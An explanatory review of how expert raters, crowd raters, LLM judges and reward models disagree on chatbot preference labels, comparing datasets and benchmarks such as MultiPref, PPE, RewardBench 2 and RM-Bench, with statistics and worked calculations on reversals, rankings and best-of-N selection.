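Trained and untrained readers can also disagree when there are no facts to look up. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by human writers with passages by language models. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers chose the models' passages for writing quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

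The trained readers also agreed with one another more about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers. A kappa of 0.08 is close to what random choices would produce, so a majority vote among a few general readers depends heavily on who is asked.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the reasons each group gave. Lay judges tended to reward writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. One, judging an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long, though long sentences are a well-known feature of his style. Experts pointed to specific observations about a character's motives and relationships.

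In that study, when the model worked from a prompt, experts chose the human passage for writing quality 82.7% of the time and lay judges chose it 44.0% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen texts), experts chose the AI passage 62.2% of the time and lay judges 68.9%. The gap between the groups fell from about 39 points to about 7 when only the texts had changed. An expert–crowd gap measured on one model's output therefore may not hold for the next model's.

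### Two crowd raters and two experts on every pair

MultiPref covers more ordinary requests to chatbots and has two crowd votes and two expert votes on each of its 10,461 pairs. Six models wrote the answers, and raters used a five-point scale to mark a clear or slight preference for either answer, or a tie.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MultiPref's creators recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and decided who was an expert based on education, such as whether a rater had a bachelor's or a graduate degree. A degree in a subject is a reasonable filter, but it doesn't show that the rater practises the subject or checked an answer before voting.

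The dataset's creators assumed that raters within each group don't vary, and left the question for later work. Jha, an independent researcher, tested this assumption in 2026 and found it false. The two experts assigned to the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, with ties counted as a third answer alongside A and B.

Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the raters within each group were unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, or about 680. They named opposite winners on about 265 of them (the 9.2% given earlier). On the other 415 or so, one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner, so most of the differences were about whether either answer was better.

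Expertise may not have caused the 9.2%, since the same rater can judge the same answers differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Over 75 comparisons, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

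A rater who picks the usual favourite in every pair 80% of the time, and the other answer 20% of the time, would repeat a choice 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, the same rate as in that study. If four such raters were split into two "experts" and two "crowd raters", both groups would be unanimous on 0.68 × 0.68 = 46% of pairs, and unanimous for opposite answers on 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 5% of pairs. The groups would therefore choose opposite answers on 11% of the pairs where each is unanimous, even though all four raters have identical tastes.

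The 68% repeat rate comes from a small study of answers that drew on a user's earlier conversations. The calculation also leaves out ties and treats all pairs as equally difficult, so 11% is not an estimate for MultiPref. But the calculation means that ordinary inconsistency alone could produce a reversal rate of 9.2%.

Jha's second comparison supports this reading. It uses MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people to compare the answers of six models, and counted them as experts because most were graduate students. Zheng and colleagues also voted on some of the same comparisons themselves.

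On 246 comparisons where the authors and the recruited experts were each unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. MultiPref's experts and crowd raters named opposite winners about as often. The similarity may be partly chance, because the two datasets use different questions and models, and 8.5% of 246 is only 21 comparisons. Still, if expertise were the main reason MultiPref's two groups named opposite winners, one would expect two groups of experts to do so less often.

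MultiPref could provide a better test, using the pairs on which two of the four raters chose A and the other two chose B. If expertise made no difference, the two experts would have agreed with each other on about a third of these pairs. A share well above a third would show a difference between the groups. Jha doesn't report this share.

### What to do when a group is split

When the two raters in a group disagree, researchers must choose a rule for labelling the pair. Jha tried several rules on MultiPref. The first row below covers the 2,885 unanimous pairs, and the other rows cover all 10,461 pairs.

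| Rule when two raters in a group disagree | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |

Suppose both crowd raters choose B, while one expert chooses A and the other chooses B. Under the last rule, the experts' split counts as A, so the study records opposite winners even though three of the four raters chose B. This happens often because MultiPref's labels lean toward B, the second answer, so when one group's split goes to A, there is a good chance that the other group has chosen B.

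Counting a split vote as a tie has the opposite effect. A split group then has no preferred answer, so the only reversals left are the 265 or so pairs on which both groups were unanimous but preferred different answers. These are 9.2% of 2,885 pairs, but only 2.5% of 10,461.

The same votes can therefore yield a reversal rate from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule, so a rate is hard to interpret without it. Jha considers 9.2% a lower bound, because pairs on which raters are unanimous are likely to be easier than the rest. But larger groups might reverse each other less, since individual inconsistencies would cancel out within each group.

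### Why the ranking of six models did not change

People often rank models by how often each one wins preference votes. Jha ranked MultiPref's six models once with the expert labels and once with the crowd labels, and got the same order. The same happened with MT-Bench's six models. Disagreements on individual pairs of answers mostly cancelled out, because some helped a given model and others hurt it.

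Only the tie-breaking rule that prefers A, then tie, then B changed the MultiPref ranking, moving four of the six models. The reverse rule moved none, so Jha attributes the change to the dataset's lean toward the second answer.

The ranking also held because most of the models' win rates were far enough apart. Changing from expert to crowd labels shifted each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours swap places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.6 points. If the differences are normally distributed, two models 4 points apart would swap about 6% of the time, and two models 0.8 points apart would swap 38% of the time.

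Jha used this to estimate the chance that at least one neighbouring pair of models would swap places in longer rankings. With six models spread evenly over the observed range, 4 points apart, the chance is 28%. With ten models, 2.2 points apart, it is 86%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%.

To check the method, Jha drew new samples from the MultiPref pairs and rebuilt both rankings each time. At least one model moved in 28% of the samples, the same figure the formula gives. This match is limited support for the formula because the real models are not evenly spaced. Two of them are only 0.8 points apart, and the formula gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping, which is higher than the 28% of samples in which any model moved. So the formula seems to overstate how often close neighbours swap, and its estimates for ten and twenty models may be too high for evenly spaced models. Jha expects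 them to be too low for real leaderboards, where models cluster more tightly.

Adding models within a fixed range of win rates brings them closer together, so a change of raters is more likely to reorder them. Part of that effect is unrelated to expertise, because replacing one pair of crowd raters with another would also shift the win rates.

Jha conjectures that a reward model, because it trains on individual pairs, inherits the disagreement between rater groups that a ranking averages out. This holds for systematic disagreement, but random differences between the groups act as label noise, and reward models can learn despite a good deal of it.

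### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied why people choose different answers, using the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they obtained and released the individual ratings that had been averaged into scores. About 1,000 crowd workers in the United States gave these ratings. The researchers counted a pair of answers as divided if raters chose different winners, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

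In samples of answer pairs that divided raters, the most commonly assigned cause of disagreement was length, which affected 38% of the sample from MultiPref and 44% of the sample from HelpSteer2. Some raters wanted more explanation and others less. Layout, such as the use of headings and lists, accounted for 20% and 32%. Some pairs were assigned more than one cause. In about a fifth of the pairs in each sample, the request was ambiguous and the two answers interpreted it differently. For example, when a prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the chatbot as a server and the other began to act like one.

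Factual mistakes, broken output and similar errors played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and should not be treated as noise. Their categories involve some judgment. When three of the authors labelled the same pairs, they reached a kappa of just under 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues didn't separate experts from crowd raters. If disagreements between the two groups have causes similar to those the study found, then on most of MultiPref's split pairs the experts preferred a different length or layout, or read the request differently, rather than catching an error the crowd had missed. On those pairs there is no obvious reason to treat the expert label as the correct one.

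The method also misses some errors. If all four raters overlook a false statement, they may well agree, and the pair never enters the sample. Hosking and colleagues' results on confident text suggest that crowd raters overlook many false statements. The share of disagreements caused by errors therefore does not measure the share of answers that contain errors.

### Reward models on divided pairs

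A well-fitted reward model should give two answers similar scores when raters divide evenly between them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 and measured the probability each one assigned to the answer it scored higher. A probability of 0.5 would mean the two answers scored equally.

The reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice. The average was 0.80 on divided pairs and 0.82 on the most divided pairs, where some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. A developer could not tell from the scores alone that raters disagreed.

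Majority labels discard the minority's votes, so the training data partly explains this result. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual vote instead, the average margins fell to 0.67 on agreed pairs and 0.66 on divided ones. The model had become less confident on both kinds of pairs without learning which ones would divide people. On HelpSteer2, under majority labels, the margins were slightly smaller on divided pairs (0.72) than on agreed ones (0.75).

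A model can give two divisive answers similar scores only if it predicts from the text alone that people will disagree. These models, trained on roughly 10,000 pairs each, had not learned to do that. Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On MultiPref, its AUC for telling significantly divided pairs from the rest was 0.62, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for the ordinary reward models and 0.5 for random guessing. Pairwise accuracy barely changed, so the improvement would not show up in a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

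Similarly, an LLM judge declared a winner on 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

### Which group the models agree with

When raters split on a pair of answers, a model that confidently picks one might agree more with the crowd or with the experts. Jha tested this with three LLM judges, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models. Each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order, on the same five-point scale the human raters used.

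| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Lean toward crowd | Reverses its pick when the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed somewhat more with the crowd than with the experts. On comparisons where crowd and expert labels differed, the first judge matched the crowd on 46.3%, the experts on 34.0% and neither on 19.7%. The other two judges were closer to an even split between the two groups.

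The agreement figures in the table cover only the comparisons where a judge gave consistent answers in both orders. Jha had committed in advance to a main analysis of all the comparisons, in which the lean was smaller, at 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points. For two of the judges, the lean was within the margin of error. Jha reports that an earlier run of the second judge on half as many comparisons was also inconclusive.

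The order of the answers had a larger effect than the choice of raters, as the last column of the table shows, and so did the format of the judge's reply. When Jha changed only the reply format, from a small structured record to a single digit, one judge gave the same verdict as before on just 47.2% of 500 items. Verdicts switched from A to B on 146 items and from B to A on 3. An effect of 4 to 7 points is hard to interpret when a change in formatting can alter half the verdicts.

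Jha first attributed the judges' lean toward the crowd to noise in the labels. If that were the cause, steadier judges would lean further, but the steadiest judge leaned least, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possible explanation, which Jha didn't test, is that developers train these models on crowd raters' preferences and the models reproduce those preferences.

Noise may still explain some of the difference. The experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs, and a tie-breaking rule set the labels for those pairs, so no judge could be expected to match those labels reliably. If the two crowd raters agreed with each other more often than the experts did, any competent judge would agree more with the crowd's labels, even if it had no preference between the groups. Jha doesn't report how often the crowd raters disagreed, and three judges that differ in many ways are too few to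 rule out this explanation.

Earlier results point in the same direction but have other weaknesses. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) prompted 11 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to reproduce human ratings from 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated more strongly with those of non-experts than with those of experts. They suggest that non-experts rely on surface features that language models also pick up, but call this speculative. The experts and non-experts had mostly rated different datasets, so the difference could come from harder tasks in the expert-rated datasets. One collection of safety ratings had separate expert and crowd versions, but the models' kappa was near or below zero with both groups, so we can't tell from it which group they resemble.

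*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compares language models with lay people and legal professionals who had answered the same survey questions about contracts, such as whether hidden fees were fair and whether a contract was enforceable. Most of the models answered more like the lay people. But the models were answering in the role of ordinary people, so this is weak evidence about how they would judge someone else's answer.

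LLM judges can also agree well with experts. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), raters with clinical training scored chatbot replies to people seeking emotional support on three defined qualities, such as how far the reply soothed the person or endorsed their view. Two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts' scores. Lay raters barely agreed with one another on the same qualities, with coefficients from 0.08 to 0.27. These experts scored defined qualities, whereas MultiPref's experts gave an overall preference. An LLM judge can probably follow an expert's standard more closely when it is written down.

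None of these studies tested trained reward models, and their results for LLM judges may not carry over to reward models. On a set of writing preferences in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models chose the preferred text 58.2% of the time on average and LLM judges 53.9%. The best reward model reached 81.8% on the English items, while the best judge reached 68.7%.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Jha's test on trained reward models. Zhang and colleagues came close when they ran two widely used ones on MultiPref. Skywork's model matched individual raters' choices 65% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 64%. These scores combine all four raters on each pair, so they don't show whether either model agreed more with the experts or the crowd. The separate votes are public, so scoring the models against each group would take little more work.

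Studies of other groups suggest that a reward model could lean toward one group's views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with survey answers from different demographic groups and found that some groups' opinions ranked consistently closer to the models' than others'. How closely a model matched people overall depended most on which reward model it was. The groups differed in characteristics such as background, not expertise, and the questions concerned social and political opinions, so no group's answers can serve as gold labels.

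*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on pairs of items that the same scientist had rated for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The models' accuracy exceeded the human benchmark, which was how often peer reviewers at academic conferences agreed on which of two submissions was better. Both the training labels and the benchmark came from experts, so the result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on general preference data agrees more with experts or with the crowd.

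## Mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers

When a question has a known answer, a program can mark replies right or wrong, so researchers do not need experts to produce the gold label. Frick and colleagues used such questions to build Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark they released in October 2024. It scores the same reward models against crowd votes and against checked answers, and papers from 2026 still report both scores.

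### What PPE contains

The crowd part consists of 16,038 Arena votes on answers by 20 leading chatbots of the time, with prompts in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues favoured chatbots trained on human feedback because they expected those chatbots' answers to be harder for a reward model to judge.

The checked part has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science, MBPP-Plus for short Python programs, and IFEval for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. One of four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each set of 32, each pair with one correct and one incorrect answer, for about 12,800 pairs in total.

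The two answers in a checked pair come from the same language model, so they tend to share a tone and layout, whereas Arena pairs answers from different chatbots with different styles. Relying on style therefore helps a reward model less on the checked pairs.

Frick and colleagues marked MATH answers with a solver that recognises equal expressions, so that 1¾ and 7/4 both count as correct. They found some of the MBPP-Plus instructions ambiguous, so they showed the language model a few tests as examples and kept a larger set for marking.

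Frick and colleagues avoided expert raters because they thought experts might introduce bias. They assumed that an expert would always prefer the correct answer, which is plausible for most pairs, but a mathematics teacher might rank a solution with the right method and one dropped minus sign above a correct guess. Similarly, IFEval fails a useful reply that runs ten words over the limit. PPE's correctness scores therefore measure agreement with a checking program, and nobody has tested how often experts would agree with the program on these pairs.

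### The two scores for each reward model

The table lists all 13 reward models in PPE and a simple rule that always prefers the longer answer. The number before a "B" in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters. PPE gives the share of checked pairs for only nine of the models, but gives the AUC (the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one) for all 13.

| Reward model | Matches the crowd vote | Picks the correct answer | AUC on checked answers |
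|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.682 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.615 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | – | 0.584 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.602 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 0.602 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | – | 0.581 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 0.620 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.599 |
| *Always pick the longer answer* | 59.8% | 46% | 0.474 |
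| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 0.605 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.619 |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 58.9% | – | 0.500 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.2% | – | 0.537 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.547 |

A rank correlation measures how closely the two standards agree on which reward models are better. It is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one list reverses the other. The rank correlation is 0.41 for the nine models with both pairwise scores, and 0.55 for all 13 models when AUC is used as the correctness score.

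Most of that agreement comes from the top and bottom of the list. Of the nine models, Athene-RM-70B ranks first on both standards and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks last on both. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.3. Their correctness scores all fall between 60% and 64%, and sampling error could move each score by about a point, so their order is partly chance.

Always picking the longer answer agrees with crowd votes more often than five of the 13 reward models do, but it scores below chance on checked answers. A reward model could therefore reach about 60% on crowd votes by learning only to prefer longer answers.

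PPE also reports scores on the votes in which the crowd chose the shorter answer. Starling-RM-34B, third in the table on crowd votes overall, matched only 39% of these, while Athene-RM-70B matched 56%. Starling's high rank seems to come in good part from favoring longer answers. Its AUC on checked answers is lower than that of seven models that matched fewer or about as many crowd votes.

### Mathematics and code

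Results differ between subjects, which the overall scores don't show. PPE gives separate crowd scores for mathematics and code prompts, which can be compared with the scores based on checked answers on MATH and MBPP-Plus.

| | Crowd votes, mathematics | Correct answers, MATH | Crowd votes, code | Correct programs, MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 68.6% | 79% | 66.9% | 68% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.5% | 73% | 63.5% | 44% |
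| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61.6% | 65% | 57.9% | 49% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.0% | 68% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 57.5% | 50% | 61.4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | 71.8% | 86% | 68.1% | 54% |

Across the nine reward models, the ranking by crowd votes and the ranking by checked answers correlate at about 0.6 in mathematics and 0.14 in code. On code, InternLM2-7B-Reward ranks third on crowd votes and last on programs that pass their tests, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranks seventh on crowd votes and first on programs that pass their tests.

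Length explains part of this. On MBPP-Plus the longer program is correct in only 31% of pairs, so always picking the shorter one would be right about 69% of the time. Only one of the nine reward models does better. Language models may write more code and comments when they are uncertain of the solution, although Frick and colleagues did not test this. OffsetBias leads on code, possibly because its developers tuned it on data meant to remove such biases.

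Arena's visitors chose the longer answer on 61% of code prompts. This doesn't mean they were usually wrong, because people ask Arena's chatbots to explain an error or design a program, and a longer answer may well serve them better. The MBPP-Plus questions, by contrast, ask for a single short function.

The reward models did worst on GPQA, scoring 53% to 59%, where guessing would score 50%. A reward model scores an answer in one pass, without working through the problem, and the language models that most of them are built on probably couldn't have solved the questions either. The best LLM judge reached 63%.

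Instructions that suit the task can make an LLM judge much more accurate on math with little change in its agreement with crowd raters. Frick and colleagues tested each judge with instructions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct MATH answer 63% of the time with the AlpacaEval instructions and 86% with the Arena-Hard instructions. Its agreement with crowd votes rose only from 65.3% to 67.3%, and its score on code barely changed (52% and 54%).

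### Why more answers can give a worse result

In best-of-N sampling, the selected answer sometimes becomes less likely to be correct as N grows. Suppose a language model solves a problem half the time, and the reward model gives most of its wrong answers a low score. But one wrong answer in ten has a feature that the reward model overrates, such as a neat table of intermediate results, and scores higher than any correct answer. A larger sample is more likely to include one of these answers, which then gets selected.

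This reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, which is better than any model in PPE. When it chooses among N answers, it picks a correct one unless an overrated answer is present or every answer is an ordinary wrong one. Overrated answers make up 5% of the total and ordinary wrong ones 45%, so

P(correct) = 0.95^N − 0.45^N

The probability that the selected answer is correct is 0.50 with one answer, 0.70 with two and 0.77 with four, then falls to 0.66 with eight and 0.19 with 32. A sample of 32 usually contains an overrated answer, and the reward model always picks it.

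Declines are milder with real reward models. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its share of correct picks across the five benchmarks peaked at 0.565 and fell to 0.462 with 32 answers. Athene-RM-70B's share fell much less on answers by Google's Gemma 2, from 0.702 to 0.681. A drop that small may be noise, because the peak of an uneven curve is at least as high as its last point.

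Athene-RM-70B was also worse at grading answers from a stronger model. Its AUC was 0.71 on answers by Llama 3 and by Gemma 2, but 0.65 on answers by GPT-4o mini. Frick and colleagues had expected this drop when they included GPT-4o mini, the more capable model.

One remedy is to measure how uncertain a reward model's scores are. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that draws many scores for each answer from a learned distribution, and treats a choice as doubtful when the runner-up often outscores the winner across these draws. Dropping the 30% most doubtful prompts raised the share of correct picks from 50.8% to 57.0% on MATH and from 44.7% to 48.3% on GPQA. The share rose by only one point on MBPP-Plus, so this measure did little to identify mistakes on code. Some of the gain may simply come from dropping hard prompts, on which fewer of the candidate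 answers were correct.

When the model has to choose an answer for every prompt, its uncertainty helps much less. Wang and colleagues lowered each answer's score in proportion to the spread of its draws, which raised the average for best-of-32 from 57.6% to 57.8%. They report that their model's average kept rising as N grew, while those of some other models levelled off or fell.

### Which score predicts the result of training

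Developers mostly want to know whether a reward model will train a good chatbot. Frick and colleagues tested this directly with nine reward models and one chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The answer it scored highest became the preferred answer in a preference pair, and an answer drawn at random from lower in the ranking became the rejected one.

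The researchers then trained a copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a language model more likely to give the preferred answers and less likely to give the rejected ones. The nine resulting chatbots differed only in which reward model had chosen their training pairs. From 10 to 16 September 2024, visitors to Arena, who could not see the models' names, cast 12,190 votes comparing these chatbots with one another and with three unaltered Llama models.

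The chatbot trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest Arena score of the nine, 1216, compared with 1178 for the original chatbot. On Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models, though popular, produced chatbots that scored 1172 to 1176, no better than the original.

Frick and colleagues compared many PPE scores with these results and found that accuracy on crowd votes was the best single predictor, while average correctness was a weaker one. In the published scores for the nine models, the correlation with Arena score is 0.71 for overall crowd accuracy and 0.60 to 0.66 for correctness, depending on how the scores are rounded. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so it is hard to tell which predictor is better.

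Agreement with crowd votes predicts chatbot quality better in some cases, and correctness does in others. InternLM2-20B-Reward beats the 7B version on correctness, but the 7B version matches more crowd votes and produced a much better chatbot (1204 against 1173). Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matches fewer crowd votes than the rule that picks the longer answer, yet its chatbot scored 1200. Its correctness score, the second best of the nine, would have been a better predictor.

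The experiment also favored crowd accuracy, because the outcome was a count of crowd votes. Arena supplied the votes in PPE, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the final comparison. If a reward model teaches a chatbot to write longer answers and Arena's visitors like them, crowd accuracy and the outcome both rise, whether or not the chatbot solves more problems. If the outcome had been the number of mathematics problems solved, correctness might have predicted it better.

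Frick and colleagues partly checked for this by recalculating the Arena scores to remove the effects of length and formatting. Crowd accuracy then predicted the scores slightly less well, while correctness predicted them as well as before. They suggest that correctness may be a more robust measure once the effects of style are removed. But voters may also reward things other than accuracy, length and formatting.

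How accurately a reward model ranked whole chatbots barely predicted how useful it was for training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the fewest crowd votes of the 13 reward models. Yet when its judgments were averaged over many votes, it ranked PPE's 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters did, and came closer than any other reward model. The chatbot trained with it was no better than the original. This fits Jha's conjecture that differences on individual pairs still matter in training even when they average out in a ranking.

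The researchers report a correlation of up to 0.80 when they judge each reward model mainly by its weakest category of prompts, reasoning that a chatbot in training can exploit any weak spot. The idea is sensible, but 0.80 is the best result from many combinations of measures and categories on the same nine models, so it is probably too high. The experiment also used only one chatbot and one training method.

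### Reward models since 2024

*Diffusion Reward Models* reports both PPE scores for 21 reward models and LLM judges, with many of the scores copied from an earlier paper. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.51, close to the figure for the 2024 models. It again depends on the best and worst models, and falls to 0.08 among the 17 that remain without the top three and the bottom one.

In that list, DeepSeek-GRM-27B ranks fourth on crowd votes (64.7%) and nineteenth on correctness (59.8%), while OffsetBias ranks nineteenth on crowd votes and fourth on correctness.

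The best model in the list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 70.6% on crowd votes and 75.1% on correctness. It beats Athene-RM-70B by four points on crowd votes and six on correctness, with a fraction of the parameters. So a reward model can improve on both at once.

Some training choices push the scores in opposite directions. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing the better response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one version to consider many criteria, such as clarity, tone and accuracy, and another to solve the task itself before judging. They then sorted the tasks in five benchmarks, including PPE, into preference tasks and correctness tasks.

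After the first stage of training, considering many criteria raised the reward model's score on preference tasks by 1.1 points and lowered it on correctness tasks by 2.0. Solving the problem first lowered the preference score by 2.3 points and raised the correctness score by 0.6. In one example, a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely to occur, the version that considered many criteria chose a reply that discussed every option in detail but picked the wrong one. The version that solved the problem first chose the correct reply.

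After a second stage of training, which rewarded each version whenever its verdict matched the label, solving the problem first no longer lowered scores on preference tasks. Both versions scored 71.0% on those tasks, but the one that solved the problem first scored 77.7% on correctness and the other 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the trade-off, and the best version was trained on both styles of reasoning, scoring 72.6% on preference tasks and 78.7% on correctness.

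The preference category measures more than agreement with the crowd, because it includes tasks from RMB, a benchmark that Malik and colleagues class among those with labels from people or LLM judges. On PPE's crowd votes alone, the version with many criteria had no advantage over the baseline in the first stage (59.5% against 60.1%).

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two standards on current chatbots. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions with checkable answers and open-ended prompts from Arena. A reward model that Arena had trained on more than five million human preferences scored the open-ended answers. For each subject, the models were ranked by their checked answers, by the reward model's scores, and by visitors' votes on Arena's public leaderboard. The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of rankings.

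| Subject | Voters and checked answers | Reward model and voters | Reward model and checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Other knowledge | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In all three subjects, the reward model's ranking is closer to the voters' than to the checked answers, as one would expect from a model trained on votes. The questions may also contribute, because the checked mathematics problems come largely from competitions such as the AIME, a hard American school contest, and Arena's visitors ask easier questions. With 18 models, a difference of 0.1 between correlations could easily be chance, but the largest gap, 0.29 in mathematics, is less likely to be.

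Li and colleagues repeated the test with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model with the best PPE scores in Wang and colleagues' list. Its rankings of the 18 chatbots correlated at only 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25 with the voters' rankings in coding, mathematics and other knowledge. With the checked answers, the correlations were 0.26, 0.46 and 0.22. PPE's answers come from 2024 chatbots, and the model's good scores on them didn't carry over to answers by chatbots two years newer. To find out whether a reward model can grade a current chatbot, a developer needs to test it on that chatbot's answers.

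### Harder tests of correctness

*RewardBench 2* is meant to measure correctness on new questions, since many reward models may have seen the prompts of older benchmarks in training. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories: factual accuracy, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. In most categories, each prompt comes with four responses, one of which is right.

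The mathematics part has 183 prompts, ranging from school physics to college calculus and combinatorics. Malik and colleagues collected answers from several language models and treated the majority answer as provisionally correct. They chose prompts with one correct and three incorrect answers, then checked each by hand.

They added a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u" to each of the 160 instruction-following prompts, then used a program to find one answer that met it and three that didn't. They also made sure that meeting the requirement hadn't made the answer worse in other ways, which makes it safer to assume that a careful reader would prefer that answer.

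Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40% on instruction following and below 70% on mathematics. But in their table of 21 top models, 18 score above 40% on instruction following and 12 score 70% or more on mathematics. The introduction may refer only to models that led the original RewardBench, or the table may include models added later. The table is the better guide to how well models could score when the paper appeared.

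In that table, the best trained reward model on mathematics, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picks the correct answer 77.6% of the time. It also leads on instruction following, with 66.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, reaches 89.8% on mathematics and 61.9% on instruction following. These scores are for a choice among four answers, so 77.6% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 78% and 93%. The 77.6% isn't directly comparable with the 79% that Athene-RM-70B achieved on MATH pairs in PPE.

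RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores responses on content when style favors the worse one. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports RM-Bench results by subject for 14 models besides its own. The four ordinary reward models among them score 53% to 71% on mathematics and 49% to 57% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Generative reward models do better, scoring up to 86.4% on mathematics and 66.6% on code.

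JudgeLRM, the model that scored 86.4%, has the lowest score on RM-Bench's chat questions (54.2%). Training a model to reason seems to have helped it most on questions that have a solution to find. Chen and colleagues' own model lists the differences between two answers and discards the superficial ones before judging. It has the best chat score (73.1%) and the third-best mathematics score (75.9%).

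The newest general-purpose models get most of RM-Bench right. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Gemini 3 Flash scores 93.8% overall and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 91.4%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o in Chen and colleagues' table. The same two models score 76.4% and 69.0% on PPE. Part of the difference must come from PPE's crowd votes, since no model can reliably predict a single visitor's vote.

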